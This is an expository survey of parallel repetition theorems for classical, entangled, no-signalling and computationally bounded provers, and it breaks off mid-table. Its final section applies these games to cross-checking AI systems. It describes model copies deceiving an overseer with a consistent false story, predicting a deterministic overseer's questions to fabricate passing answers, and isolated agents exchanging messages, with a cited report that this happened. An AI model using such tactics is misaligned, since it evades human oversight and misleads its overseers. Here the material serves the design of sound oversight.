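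Liu and colleagues note that a strong parallel repetition theorem for a certain class of multiplayer games would imply that some problems take more than linear time on non-uniform Turing machines, a result complexity theorists have long sought. Dinur and colleagues see the same obstacle in communication problems where each of several parties sees every input except their own. There are theorems about solving many copies of a two-party communication problem at once, but in 2016 nothing similar was known for three or more parties.

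## Provers who share entanglement or no-signalling correlations

Ordinary provers each answer with a function of their own question and possibly some shared random bits. If Alice and Bob instead share an entangled pair of particles, each can take one particle into a separate room and measure it when the questions arrive. The results can be correlated in ways that shared random bits cannot reproduce, although neither prover learns anything about the other's question.

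### Three values for one game

An entangled strategy consists of a shared quantum state ψ and a measurement for each question to each prover. In *The Hilbertian Tensor Norm and Entangled Two-Prover Games*, Dukaric (2018) writes the probability of answers a and b to questions x and y as ⟨ψ|M(x,a) ⊗ N(y,b)|ψ⟩, where M(x,a) is the operator for outcome a of Alice's measurement for x, and N(y,b) is the operator for outcome b of Bob's measurement for y. The entangled value, val_ent(G), is the highest winning probability that such strategies can approach with states of any size.

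A no-signalling strategy leaves out the physics. For each question pair, the provers may draw their answers from any joint distribution, as long as the distribution of each prover's own answer depends only on that prover's question. Theorists use the best winning probability of these strategies, val_ns(G), mainly as a tool, because a linear program computes it exactly and it bounds the other two values from above:

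val(G) ≤ val_ent(G) ≤ val_ns(G).

| Game, one copy | Ordinary | Entangled | No-signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.75 | 0.854 | 1 |
| Odd cycle, 1,001 nodes | 0.9995 | 0.9999988 | 1 |
| Holenstein's bit game | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Popescu and Rohrlich found the no-signalling strategy that always wins CHSH. For each question pair, two of the four answer pairs win, and the provers get one of these at random. Alice's bit is then a fair coin toss whatever Bob's question was, and Bob's is too, whatever Alice's question was. The same strategy works for any unique game with one fixed rule per question pair, so no-signalling provers can always win every copy of such a game, however many the verifier sends.

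Entanglement and no-signalling correlations do not help the provers in the bit game. Let p and q be the probabilities that Alice and Bob answer 0 to question 0. No-signalling provers win on (0,1) with probability at most p, on (1,0) with probability at most q, and on (0,0) with probability at most (1 − p) + (1 − q). These bounds average 2/3. Since ordinary provers can win two copies with probability 2/3, the classical, entangled and no-signalling values are all 2/3 for two copies as well as for one.

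### Why entangled XOR games repeat perfectly

Cleve and colleagues proved that val_ent(Gⁿ) = val_ent(G)ⁿ for every XOR game, so entangled provers gain nothing by coordinating across copies.

The proof relies on Tsirelson's description of entangled strategies for one-bit answers. Each question gets a unit vector, u_x for Alice and v_y for Bob, and the provers give equal answers with probability (1 + ⟨u_x, v_y⟩)/2. Every entangled strategy gives such vectors, and any such vectors come from an entangled strategy. Let the bias β be the provers' best chance of winning minus their chance of losing, so that val_ent = (1 + β)/2. For CHSH, β is the maximum of

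¼ · (⟨u₀, v₀ + v₁⟩ + ⟨u₁, v₀ − v₁⟩).

This is at most a quarter of the sum of the lengths of v₀ + v₁ and v₀ − v₁. The squares of these lengths sum to 4, so the lengths sum to at most 2√2. The bias is therefore at most √2/2, about 0.707. Perpendicular v₀ and v₁ achieve this bound, so the value is cos²(π/8), about 0.854.

Let zᵢ again be +1 for a win in copy i and −1 for a loss. As with the multiplayer XOR games, the chance of winning all n copies is the expected product of the zᵢ in a set S, averaged over all sets S of copies. That product depends only on the sum of the answers over S, so its expectation is at most the bias of a larger XOR game. If the biases multiply, the expectation is at most β raised to the size of S, and averaging over all sets shows that the chance of winning all n copies is at most ((1 + β)/2)ⁿ.

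We still have to show that the biases multiply. The provers can easily achieve at least the product of the biases by taking tensor products of their vectors for the separate games, since the inner products then multiply. To show that they can't do better, we need an upper bound on the bias that also multiplies.

1. Make a table T with entries ±P(x,y), positive where equal answers win and negative where different answers win.
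2. Choose a probability p_x for each of Alice's questions and q_y for each of Bob's, and divide each entry by √(p_x·q_y).
3. If the resulting matrix never lengthens a vector by more than a factor β, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no choice of unit vectors gives a bias above β.

By semidefinite programming duality, the best such bound equals the best bias. When two games are played together, their probabilities multiply, so the matrix for the pair is the tensor product of the two games' matrices. The largest factor by which it scales a vector's length is therefore the product of the largest factors for the two matrices. For CHSH with all probabilities equal to 1/2, the matrix has entries ±1/2 and scales the length of every vector by 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Dukaric gives another proof, in which the bias is a multiplicative norm on games.

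Two copies of CHSH show what this means for coordination.

| Two copies of CHSH | Average of z₁ | Average of z₂ | Average of z₁z₂ | Chance of winning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary provers, separate play | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Ordinary provers, coordinated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Entangled provers, separate play | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.729 |

Neither ordinary nor entangled provers can raise the average of z₁z₂ above 1/2. Ordinary provers must coordinate their answers across the two copies to reach this limit. Entangled provers reach it by playing each copy separately, so they gain nothing by coordinating. Their best probability of winning all n copies is exactly (cos²(π/8))ⁿ.

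The bound for entangled provers also applies to ordinary provers, who are a special case. Their chance of winning all n copies of CHSH is at most 0.854ⁿ, which is below 1/2 once n reaches 5.

Strong repetition fails for ordinary provers in the odd cycle game, but perfect repetition holds for entangled provers, whose best chance of winning k copies is exactly their best chance of winning one copy raised to the power k. On a cycle of 1,001 nodes, entangled provers lose a single copy about 1.2 times in a million, so they can win all of 10,000 copies about 99% of the time by playing each copy separately. Ordinary provers using Raz's strategy provably win all 10,000 at least 60% of the time.

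### The line game

Strong parallel repetition still holds for linear games, which are unique games in which the verifier checks only the difference of the two answers. Kempe, Regev and Toner showed that if a linear game has entangled value 1 − ε, then n copies have entangled value at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ. For unique games in general they proved a bound of (1 − ε²/16)ⁿ. Kempe and Regev then showed, in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*, that the square in this bound is necessary.

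Their example uses a line of m nodes. The verifier sends the provers either the same node or two neighbouring nodes, choosing uniformly among the 2m − 1 possibilities. The provers answer 1 or 2 and must always agree. They must also answer 1 when both receive the leftmost node and 2 when both receive the rightmost.

Provers who always answer 1 lose only at the right end, with probability 1/(2m − 1). No-signalling provers cannot do better. To win at both ends, they must always answer 1 on the left and always answer 2 on the right, so their answer distributions must shift somewhere along the line. Wherever Alice's and Bob's distributions differ by a statistical distance d, their answers differ with probability at least d. The losing probabilities over all the checks therefore add up to at least 1, so the ordinary, entangled and no-signalling values all equal 1 − 1/(2m − 1).

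With many copies, ordinary provers can spread the shift over the whole line. Each node gets an angle that rises evenly from 0° at the left end to 90° at the right, and a prover asked about that node answers 1 with probability equal to the squared cosine of the angle. Both provers draw their whole list of answers with Holenstein's shared darts. At the ends the answer is certain and correct, so they win every copy whenever their lists agree. As in Raz's strategy, the distance between their distributions grows only like √n/m. For 1,001 nodes and 10,000 copies, the distance averages at most 0.111, so the provers win every copy at least 80% of the time, compared with 0.7% if they always answered 1.

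Since these provers use no entanglement, strong repetition fails for classical, entangled and no-signalling provers alike. Kempe and Regev also turn the line game into a unique game with three answers, for which strong repetition still fails. Unique games with two answers are XOR games, which repeat perfectly when the provers share entanglement.

### Preparing a state instead of a list

For general entangled games, the ordinary proof runs into a new difficulty. Besides sampling the questions and answers of a winning run, the provers have to prepare the quantum state they would share in that run, and this state depends on both real questions.

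Jain, Pereszlényi and Yao (2013), in *A parallel repetition theorem for entangled two-player one-round games under product distributions*, solved this for free games, where the questions are independent. They use Uhlmann's theorem, which implies that if two pure states shared by Alice and Bob look nearly alike on Bob's side, Alice can turn one into nearly the other by acting on her side alone.

1. The provers start with a shared state that does not depend on their real questions.
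2. A win in the copies already fixed reveals little about Alice's question in most other copies. Bob's side therefore looks nearly the same whatever her question is, and Alice can adjust the state to fit it.
3. Bob adjusts the state to fit his own question in the same way. Because the questions are independent, the two adjustments together give nearly the right state.

The resulting bound is (1 − ε³)^(Ω(n/ℓ)), where 1 − ε is now the entangled value. It has the same form as Holenstein's bound for ordinary provers. Around the same time, Dinur, Steurer and Vidick proved exponential decay for entangled projection games by extending the linear-algebra method.

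When the questions are correlated, the provers may have no common starting state. Kempe and Vidick avoided this problem in *Parallel Repetition of Entangled Games* (2010) by changing the verifier to use a mixture of "compare" and "confuse" rounds, adapted from Feige and Kilian. The value of their repeated game falls only polynomially in the number of copies. Yuen later proved polynomial decay for every two-player entangled game without changing the verifier.

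### Anchoring

Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen obtained exponential decay by changing the game slightly. In each copy, the verifier replaces Alice's question with a dummy symbol ⊥ with some fixed probability α, and does the same for Bob's question independently. It accepts automatically if either prover receives ⊥. The new game has value

1 − (1 − α)²·ε,

because the provers face an ordinary round with probability (1 − α)². With α = 1/10, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.919, and a value of 1 stays 1. The verifier can then repeat the anchored game, usually with somewhat more copies to make up for the free passes.

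The dummy symbol supplies the missing starting point, the state for questions (⊥, ⊥), which the provers can share in advance. When the real questions are x and y, Alice moves this state to the one for (x, ⊥), and Bob could likewise move it to the one for (⊥, y). Each move changes only one question while the other stays at ⊥, so Uhlmann's theorem applies. Doing both moves at once gives nearly the state for (x, y). This works even if x and y are strongly correlated, because whatever real question a prover receives, the other prover receives ⊥ with probability α.

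The method also applies to games with more than two players. The 2025 preprint *Parallel repetition of expanded, and multiplayer, Quantum games* states an exponential bound for anchored games with several players, each of whom moves from the dummy state to their own question.

### Exponential decay for every two-player game

In 2026 anchoring stopped being necessary for exponential decay in two-player games. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, credits OpenAI with the first proof that the entangled value of every two-player game below value 1 falls exponentially. OpenAI's bound has ε¹³ in the exponent, and Song reduced the power to 3. Jain's preprint, dated 15 October, gives a different proof of Song's rate:

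val_ent(Gⁿ) ≤ e^(−cε³n/L),

where c is a universal constant and L is the number of bits in a pair of answers (at least 1). Jain gives no numerical value for c in the theorem, so it does not say how many copies a particular game needs.

The difficulty was to find a measure of information that is small exactly when the provers can prepare the right state. Jain illustrates this with two examples. In the first, the questions are independent random bits and the provers need the state (|00⟩ + (−1)^(xy)|11⟩)/√2. Each particle on its own looks completely random whatever the questions are, so the measure from the ordinary proof is zero. But if the provers could prepare this state, they could measure it and always win CHSH, which is impossible. In the second example, both provers receive the same random bit and need only a fixed state, so they have nothing to do, yet the measure that works for independent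 questions equals one bit per copy.

Jain instead compares each prover's view with a state that keeps the original correlation between the questions. This measure detects the first problem and is zero in the second example. When the measure is small, each prover can describe a state using only their own question, and the two descriptions nearly match. The provers can then prepare that state using a quantum form of correlated sampling, which Song improved, and each applies a local correction. Song's proof uses the same sampling step, so the two proofs are not fully independent checks of the result.

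The same argument works when the verifier tolerates some losses. The provers win at least a 1 − ε + δ fraction of the copies with probability at most e^(−c′δ⁵n/(ε²L)), where c′ is another universal constant.

Real particles are noisy, which should make the provers weaker. *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement* (2026) partly addresses this with repetition bounds for several kinds of noise. For CHSH, its bound improves on the noiseless rate of 0.854 per copy only when the noise has nearly destroyed the entanglement. On a scale where 1 is a perfect pair and pairs at about 0.33 or below are no longer entangled, the bound is an improvement only up to 0.36.

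### Two no-signalling provers

No-signalling provers are stronger than entangled ones, but their two-player theorem is older and easier to prove. Holenstein showed that a game with no-signalling value v satisfies

val_ns(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − (1 − v)²/1000)ⁿ.

The bound does not depend on the answer length, and its exponent on 1 − v is 2 instead of 3. The line game shows that this exponent is the best possible.

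The proof is short because the provers don't need to build anything from shared random bits. Suppose they win m copies with probability p. In a no-signalling strategy, Alice's answers reveal nothing about Bob's questions beyond what her own questions reveal. The entropy count from Raz's theorem shows that this stays nearly true in most other copies after the win, and the same holds for Bob's answers. The distribution of answers in such a copy is therefore close to a no-signalling one, and Holenstein shows that a small change makes it exactly no-signalling. It is then a legal strategy for a single copy, so for some copy j,

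Pr[W_j | W_S] ≤ v + 10·√(log₂(1/p)/(n − m)).

The provers never have to agree on a record of past answers, which is where the answer length entered the ordinary proof.

If v is below 1, the theorem can also improve the bound for ordinary provers. For the bit game, it guarantees a value below 1/2 at about 6,200 copies, compared with about 225,000 for Holenstein's general theorem. It gives no useful bound for CHSH and other games that no-signalling provers always win.

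### Three players who never do worse

With three players, repetition can fail to lower the no-signalling value at all. In the anti-correlation game, two of the three players receive 1 and must answer with different bits. Holmgren and Yang proved in *(A Counterexample to) Parallel Repetition for Non-Signaling Multi-Player Games* that the no-signalling value of this game is 2/3 for any number of copies.

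A no-signalling strategy must also specify how the players answer combinations of questions the verifier never asks, such as 1 for all three players. Each answer is a bit, so at most two of the three pairs of players can give different answers to that combination. The probability that two players differ cannot depend on the third player's question, so the winning probabilities for the three possible pairs add up to at most 2, and their average is at most 2/3.

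One strategy wins all n copies with probability 2/3. Each player's answers are fair coin tosses in the copies where they receive 1, and 0 in the other copies. The two players' answers are correlated.

- **If no copy sends 1 to all three players,** a single hidden coin decides for all of them. With probability 2/3, the two players who receive 1 in a copy give opposite bits, in every copy. Otherwise they give equal bits in every copy.
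- **If some copy sends 1 to all three players,** a random player is the odd one out. That player's bits are opposite to those of each other player wherever both receive 1, and the other two players' bits are equal wherever both receive 1.

In both cases, any two players give opposite bits in all their shared copies with probability 2/3 and equal bits in all of them with probability 1/3. Two players who compared everything they had seen could not tell which case they were in, so they learn nothing about the third player's questions from their answers. The verifier asks only questions of the first kind, and on those the players win all copies at once with probability 2/3.

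The players lose nothing in the second case because it never comes up. Holmgren and Yang turn this into a general criterion in *Characterizing Parallel Repetition of Non-Signaling Games*. They use Lancien and Winter's sub-no-signalling strategies, in which the players may decline to answer with a probability that depends on all their questions together. Under repetition, the no-signalling value of a game falls exponentially if the best such strategy wins with probability below 1, and otherwise it stays above a positive constant. In the anti-correlation game, players who decline only when all three receive 1 win every time.

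Tyagi and Watanabe (2019), in *A New Proof of Nonsignalling Multiprover Parallel Repetition Theorem*, note that declining never helps two players, which agrees with Holenstein's theorem. With more players, declining cannot give a perfect strategy if every combination of questions has positive probability and the no-signalling value is below 1. The no-signalling value of such games therefore falls exponentially under parallel repetition. If the verifier in the anti-correlation game sent 1 to all three players in 1% of copies and accepted any answers there, the players could no longer decline without penalty, and the no-signalling value would fall exponentially.

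## Provers with limited computing power

The provers so far have had unlimited computing power. An interactive argument is a protocol that is sound only against provers who run in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the cryptographic keys. Playing copies one after another lowers the error of arguments exponentially, as it does for proofs. A single unlimited prover gains nothing from playing the copies in parallel, and *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) shows that this holds even when the prover and verifier exchange quantum messages. A limited prover, however, can sometimes gain from parallel play.

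### Playing the verifier's part

Goldreich's proof for a single prover does not apply to arguments, because a limited prover may be unable to find the best message at every step. A proof for arguments has to be a reduction, which turns a prover B that wins k parallel copies too often into a prover A that wins a single copy too often. The proof of Raz's theorem does this too, but for arguments A must also be efficient.

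A puts the real verifier in one of the k positions, plays the other k − 1 verifiers itself, and passes on B's answers. To steer towards runs in which B wins all k games, A must judge how likely an unfinished conversation is to end that way. The obvious way is to finish the conversation many times and count the wins. A knows the coins of the verifiers it plays, but it has seen only the real verifier's messages, so to continue that game it must find coins that would have produced them. With unlimited computing power, A could search through all possible coins, but with limited power this may be infeasible. For example, if the real verifier has sent an encrypted bit, finding the coins behind it amounts to breaking the encryption.

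### Passing on an encrypted bit

The 1997 counterexample of Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor relies on this difficulty. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, restate it with a public key and a secret key that only the honest prover has. The version for two parallel copies has four messages.

1. The verifier picks a random bit b, encrypts it using a random string r, and sends the ciphertext B.
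2. The prover decrypts B, encrypts the same bit again with a new random string, and sends the result, C.
3. The verifier reveals b and r.
4. The prover reveals the bit and the random string behind C. The verifier accepts if they do produce C, the bit equals b, and C differs from B.

A cheating prover without the secret key has to send C before learning b. The encryption must be non-malleable, meaning that nobody without the secret key can turn one ciphertext into a different one with related contents. The prover therefore has to guess b, and its probability of winning is within a negligible amount of 1/2, where "negligible" means shrinking faster than 1 over any polynomial as the keys get longer.

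In two parallel copies, the prover sends each verifier the other verifier's ciphertext.

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends | B₁, which hides b₁ | B₂, which hides b₂ |
| Prover sends | B₂ | B₁ |
| Verifier reveals | b₁ and r₁ | b₂ and r₂ |
| Prover reveals | b₂ and r₂ | b₁ and r₁ |
| Verifier accepts if | b₂ = b₁ | b₁ = b₂ |

The prover never decrypts anything. B₁ and B₂ are almost certainly different, so neither verifier gets its own ciphertext back. Both accept when b₁ = b₂ and both reject otherwise, so the prover wins both copies with probability 1/2, as in Feige's game. In a talk, Haitner (2009) pictured the ciphertexts as locked safes that the prover hands from one verifier to the other. The prover can't do this in sequential play, because the second ciphertext does not exist yet when the prover needs it.

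None of this contradicts the product bound for unlimited provers. An unlimited prover could decrypt B and win with probability 1, in one copy or in any number of copies.

In the version that defeats k copies, each verifier encrypts a bit b and expects k − 1 ciphertexts from the prover, whose hidden bits must add up to b modulo 2. The cheating prover sends each verifier the ciphertexts of all the others. If three verifiers hide 1, 0 and 1, the first checks that 0 + 1 = 1, the second that 1 + 1 = 0, and the third that 1 + 0 = 1, so all three accept. In general, all k accept when the k bits have an even sum, which happens half the time. The construction needs non-malleable encryption, which exists if trapdoor permutations exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret).

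### When an extra copy raises the error

Adding a copy of a two-prover game never raises its value, because the provers could have made up the extra questions themselves. But a prover with limited computing power cannot make up the messages of a verifier who holds a secret the prover lacks. Pietrzak and Wikström give an example in which the verifier has the secret key. The verifier sends a ciphertext B that encrypts a bit. The prover may send back any other ciphertext, and the verifier decrypts it. The prover must then name the bit encrypted in B.

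If the encryption stays secure even when the prover can have other ciphertexts decrypted, the prover wins a single copy about half the time. When k copies run in parallel under the same key, the prover can send each verifier the next verifier's ciphertext to decrypt, and so learn every bit. It wins ten parallel copies almost always, but ten sequential copies only about once in a thousand attempts.

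### One protocol for every number of copies

The protocol of Bellare and colleagues leaves open the possibility that repetition always works when the messages have a fixed length. To defeat k copies, each verifier has to read k − 1 ciphertexts, so a protocol built to defeat ten copies does not defeat a hundred. Provers who pass ciphertexts around within groups of ten win all hundred copies with probability 1/1024, which is far above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ but still small. Raz's theorem also gives a slower decay for longer answers.

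Pietrzak and Wikström rule this out with a single eight-message protocol. One copy has error below 3/4, but no polynomial number of copies run in parallel brings the error below 1/17. Running a hundred copies in sequence would bring it below one in a trillion.

The prover now chooses how many ciphertexts to use. Instead of sending them, it sends a short hash of the whole list. It then gives a universal argument, a short protocol showing that it knows a list with that hash that does not contain the verifier's ciphertext. The verifier's work in a universal argument hardly depends on the length of the list. After the verifier opens its ciphertext, the prover sends a hash of all its openings and gives a second universal argument that they are correct.

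Numbers from 0 to 16 replace the hidden bits. The prover's numbers and the verifier's must add up to a multiple of 17. A prover who uses the other verifiers' ciphertexts wins all the copies when the k numbers add up to a multiple of 17, which happens with probability 1/17.

The change from 2 to 17 makes up for losses in the security proof. Pietrzak and Wikström turn a prover who wins one copy with probability δ into a method of guessing the encrypted number that is right with probability close to δ²/8, or about 7% when δ is 3/4. That would be worse than a coin toss if the encrypted number were a bit, but it breaks the encryption when there are 17 possible numbers, because a blind guess is then right only 5.9% of the time.

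The final version replaces encryption with commitments, which fix a value that is revealed later, so it needs no shared key. It relies on collision-free hash functions and on commitments that are non-malleable in a suitable sense. Both must be secure against adversaries with somewhat more than polynomial time, because the prover's list may be longer than any fixed polynomial.

This protocol does not prove any statement, but one can combine it with an ordinary argument whose error is negligible by letting the prover choose which of the two to run. An honest prover runs the ordinary argument, and a cheating prover runs the flawed protocol. The result is an argument for a real statement, and parallel repetition still fails for it.

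Pietrzak and Wikström left open whether a single protocol with four to seven messages can have the same defect. They did find a four-message example in an idealised model of a group where inverting a random element is hard. Its error stays at about 1/2 for every polynomial number of copies.

### Verifiers whose messages a prover can imitate

The cheating prover in the four-message counterexample relies on each verifier sending two messages, first a ciphertext and then its opening. Bellare and colleagues proved that parallel repetition lowers the error exponentially in protocols with at most three messages, where the verifier sends only one.

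The other large class is public-coin protocols, in which the verifier sends only the results of fresh coin tosses. A message from another copy is useless to the prover because the prover could have tossed the coins itself. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that repetition reduces the error of these protocols when the number of rounds is constant. Håstad, Pass, Pietrzak and Wikström extended this to any polynomial number of rounds, and Chung and Liu improved the bound on the error to ε^k for k copies of a protocol with error ε.

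The reduction of Håstad and colleagues shows what A can do when it knows how to continue every copy.

1. A places the real verifier in a random position i.
2. In each round, A receives the real verifier's coins, draws coins for the other k − 1 verifiers, and plays out the rest of the conversation with random coins for all k.
3. If all k verifiers would accept, A keeps this round's coins and sends the real verifier B's answer in position i. Otherwise it rewinds B to the start of the round and draws again.

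This leads A along a run that B wins. The remaining worry is that the real verifier's coins look different from the coins in position i of a winning run. The entropy count from Raz's theorem limits the difference. If B wins with probability ζ, the average distance is at most √(log₂(1/ζ)/k) per round, and over m rounds A wins with probability at least

1 − O(m·√(log₂(1/ζ)/k)).

Suppose B wins 10,000 copies of a five-round protocol with probability 1/1000. Ignoring the hidden constant, the loss is about 0.16, so A wins a single copy about 84% of the time. If the protocol has error 1/2, A can't win that often, so no such B exists. The resulting bound on B's winning probability ζ falls exponentially in k/m², where k is the number of copies and m is the number of rounds. A has no second prover to coordinate with, so the proof doesn't need Holenstein's correlated sampling.

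### Stopping at random

The counterexamples show that parallel repetition does not work for private-coin protocols in general unless the verifier is changed. Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* makes a small change to the verifier. Suppose the protocol has m rounds, each consisting of a message from the verifier and a reply. At the end of each round, with probability 1/(2m), the verifier accepts and ends the protocol.

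This does not reduce honest provers' chance of winning. Cheating provers win automatically when the verifier stops early, but the verifier plays to the end at least half the time, so an error of ε rises to at most (1 + ε)/2. For example, an error of 1/2 becomes at most 3/4.

Random stopping lets A simulate a possible continuation of the conversation without knowing the real verifier's coins. A assumes that the real verifier stops at the end of the current round and so sends no more messages. A plays all the other verifiers itself, so it knows their coins.

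The assumption could mislead A if B does worse when the verifier in that position stops. This can't be true of many positions. Suppose m = 2, so each verifier stops with probability 1/4 at the end of a round, and B still has at least a one in a thousand chance of winning. Call a position sensitive if B always fails when the verifier there stops. B can then win only if no verifier in a sensitive position stops. With 25 sensitive positions, the probability of this would be (3/4)²⁵, which is less than one in a thousand, so there are at most 24. If there are 10,000 copies and A chooses its position at random, it picks a sensitive one at most 0.24% of the time. Haitner's proof also covers positions where a stop changes B's chances without always making it fail.

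Random stopping also undermines the attack in which the prover passes one verifier's ciphertext on to the others. If a verifier stops after the first round, it never opens its ciphertext, so the prover cannot open it for the other verifiers. With twenty copies and a stopping probability of 1/4, all the verifiers get past the first round only 0.3% of the time.

Haitner's bound on the chance of winning all k copies is

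e^(−c(1 − ε)²k/(4m⁴)),

or a negligible amount if that is larger, where c is a universal constant. He gives a similar bound for a verifier who accepts when at least t copies do. The dependence on m is costly. Even if c were 1, a two-round protocol with error 1/2 would need about 3,500 copies to bring the bound down to one in a million, and a ten-round protocol about 2.2 million. The negligible amount stays because A has to run B about 1/ζ times to see a win, so the reduction is efficient only if ζ is not too small. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) takes up a wider class of protocols, in which a prover can simulate the verifier's future only some of the time, as with random stopping.

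### Provers with quantum computers

All of these reductions rewind B and try again. If B is a quantum computer, this may be impossible, because measuring its answer can disturb its state, and A cannot copy an unknown state beforehand. This problem can arise even when the verifier and the messages are classical.

Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, deal with this problem for public-coin protocols. They start from an existing repair procedure, which returns B to a state that wins nearly as often as before. But the repaired state may differ from the original and may hold information about the questions A has already tried. B could then fail on every list that contains the real verifier's question and still do well on random lists. Huang and Kalai therefore give B more dummy questions than its memory can hold, so that it cannot retain the real one. A has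 to know the size of B's memory to do this.

For k parallel copies of a protocol with m messages and error s, their bound is roughly 2^(−c(1−s)²k/m²) for some constant c > 0, plus a negligible amount. If c were 1, a thousand copies of a ten-message protocol with error 1/2 would still have a bound of about 18%. They also cover verifiers who accept even if the prover loses some of the copies, and three-message private-coin protocols, for which Bostanci, Qian, Spooner and Yuen had proved a tighter result in 2024. The question remained open for private-coin protocols with more messages.

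### Encrypting the verifier's messages

Brakerski, Huang and colleagues solved that case in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (September 2026) by changing the protocol, using a method that Chung and Liu introduced for ordinary computers. The verifier sends every message under homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The honest prover computes its replies on the encrypted messages, and the verifier decrypts them. Each copy has its own keys, which change every round. The verifier also sends the previous round's secret key, encrypted under the new public key, so that the honest prover can keep using the earlier conversation.

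The new protocol has the same number of rounds and the same error as the old one, up to negligible amounts. If the old one has error ε against quantum provers, then k parallel copies of the new one have error at most

ε^k + a negligible amount.

If the verifier accepts when at least t copies accept, the bound is the chance of at least t successes in k independent attempts that each succeed with probability ε, again plus a negligible amount. With ε = 1/2, a prover passes eight or more of ten copies at most about 5.5% of the time. Neither bound depends on the number of rounds. A prover who plays each copy separately achieves these probabilities, apart from the negligible term, which Brakerski and colleagues think is probably unavoidable. The threshold bound improves on earlier results even for classical provers.

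The encryption helps A the same way random stopping does. A cannot predict the real verifier's future messages, but it can replace them with encryptions of zero, which B cannot distinguish from the real ones. A still cannot determine whether the real verifier will accept, because that depends on private coins. Brakerski and colleagues have A rely instead on the other k − 1 copies, whose outcomes it can check.

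This guide fails against some provers. Suppose B wins all ten copies 1% of the time and otherwise loses exactly one, chosen at random. The nine copies that A can see are then all wins about 10.9% of the time, but B wins the real copy in only about 9% of those runs. Against such a prover, the reduction instead plays one copy itself and uses B to attack the other nine. B wins all nine 10.9% of the time, whereas a prover who won each copy independently, and all ten 1% of the time, would win all nine only about 1.6% of the time. Removing copies in this way eventually leaves either a single copy that the prover wins too often, or a set of copies in which the others are a reliable guide to the real one.

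For a quantum B, A encrypts zero using a superposition of random strings, which gives a superposition of encryptions. When a real message arrives, A rotates B's state back to where it was before A selected for wins in the other copies, replaces zero with the message, and rotates forward again. Because the encryption is secure, the result is almost the state A would have reached if it had known the message from the beginning. A needs many copies of B's starting state to find a winning run.

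Brakerski and colleagues apply the theorem to QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the evidence for a statement is a quantum state. Assuming only quantum homomorphic encryption, they obtain arguments for QMA with short messages, a constant number of rounds and negligible error. Earlier constructions with these properties also needed indistinguishability obfuscation, a much stronger assumption.

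## Batching cross-check questions to AI systems

Two copies of a language model can act as the two provers. Suppose an AI system claims to have a timetable that meets all of a university's scheduling constraints, each of which involves three classes. The overseer, a person or another program, picks a random constraint, asks one copy when its three classes meet, and asks the other copy when one of those classes meets. The overseer accepts if the three times satisfy the constraint and the copies agree about the class they have in common. This is the clause–variable game with classes in place of variables. If every possible timetable breaks at least a tenth of the constraints, the copies fail with probability at least 1/30. Putting twenty such questions into one prompt for each copy gives the twenty-fold parallel repetition of this game.

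Simpler checks of this type already exist. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that reads a model's answer and explanation, writes yes-or-no follow-up questions, and predicts which replies would be consistent with the explanation. It then compares the model's replies with these predictions.

### A consistent story has value 1

Copies with the same weights behave as if they had agreed on a plan beforehand. The value of a game already allows for an agreed plan and shared random numbers, so the copies gain nothing by sampling their words with the same random numbers. Their limited computing power can only keep their chance of winning below the value. Replacing one copy with another company's model may make the provers worse at deceiving the overseer, but it does not change the value.

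The theorems apply only to games of value less than 1, and many natural cross-checks have value 1. Suppose both copies have read a contract and falsely claim that it contains no penalty clause. The overseer asks about payment dates, termination and liability, and accepts if the answers are consistent. The copies can answer as though they had read the same contract without that clause, and they will pass however many questions the overseer asks. The timetable claim is different because the overseer checks the answers against constraints that no timetable satisfies.

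A value below 1 can still be very close to 1. If a timetable breaks only one of 1,000 constraints, the copies can win a single round with probability as high as 2,999/3,000. Even if the chances multiply from round to round, it takes about 13,800 rounds to bring their chance of winning every round below 1%.

For most claims, nobody knows the game's value. The overseer can't find an upper bound on it by counting how often the copies fail, because the copies may not be playing optimally.

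### Guessable questions and hidden messages

The theorems hold even if the provers know how the verifier chooses its questions, but the verifier must draw each question pair independently. Asking twenty rewordings of one question is no better than asking it once. A language model acting as overseer might write its questions at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word. A copy could then run the same model on the same claim and predict both lists of questions. In the timetable game, the copies would know which constraint each pair of questions came from, and could invent times that satisfy that constraint alone. The overseer can prevent this by using random numbers that the copies can't see to pick from a long list of questions.

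The copies must also be unable to communicate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) points out that in practice a verifier cannot check whether a prover has memory or whether two provers are independent. An August 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages, according to the summary in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

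A small leak does limited damage. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) defines proofs that stay sound when the provers exchange up to ℓ bits, and a short argument bounds what those bits are worth in any game. Suppose that with ℓ bits of conversation the copies win with probability w. Without a channel, they could take ℓ random bits from a shared string and each act as if these were the conversation. This guess is right with probability 2^(−ℓ), so they would win with probability at least 2^(−ℓ)·w. Hence

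w ≤ 2^ℓ · val(G).

A word from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. If each round of the game halves the copies' chance of winning, one leaked word can therefore offset at most 17 rounds.

### One prompt, one conversation or a fresh copy

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can put all the questions in one prompt, ask them one after another in the same conversation, or ask each in a new context without the others. The difference matters in Feige's game, where the provers win one copy half the time and win both of two parallel copies also half the time.

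| Design | Questions a copy has seen when it answers pair i | Best chance of winning two pairs | Best chance of winning twenty pairs | Best chance of winning at least 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
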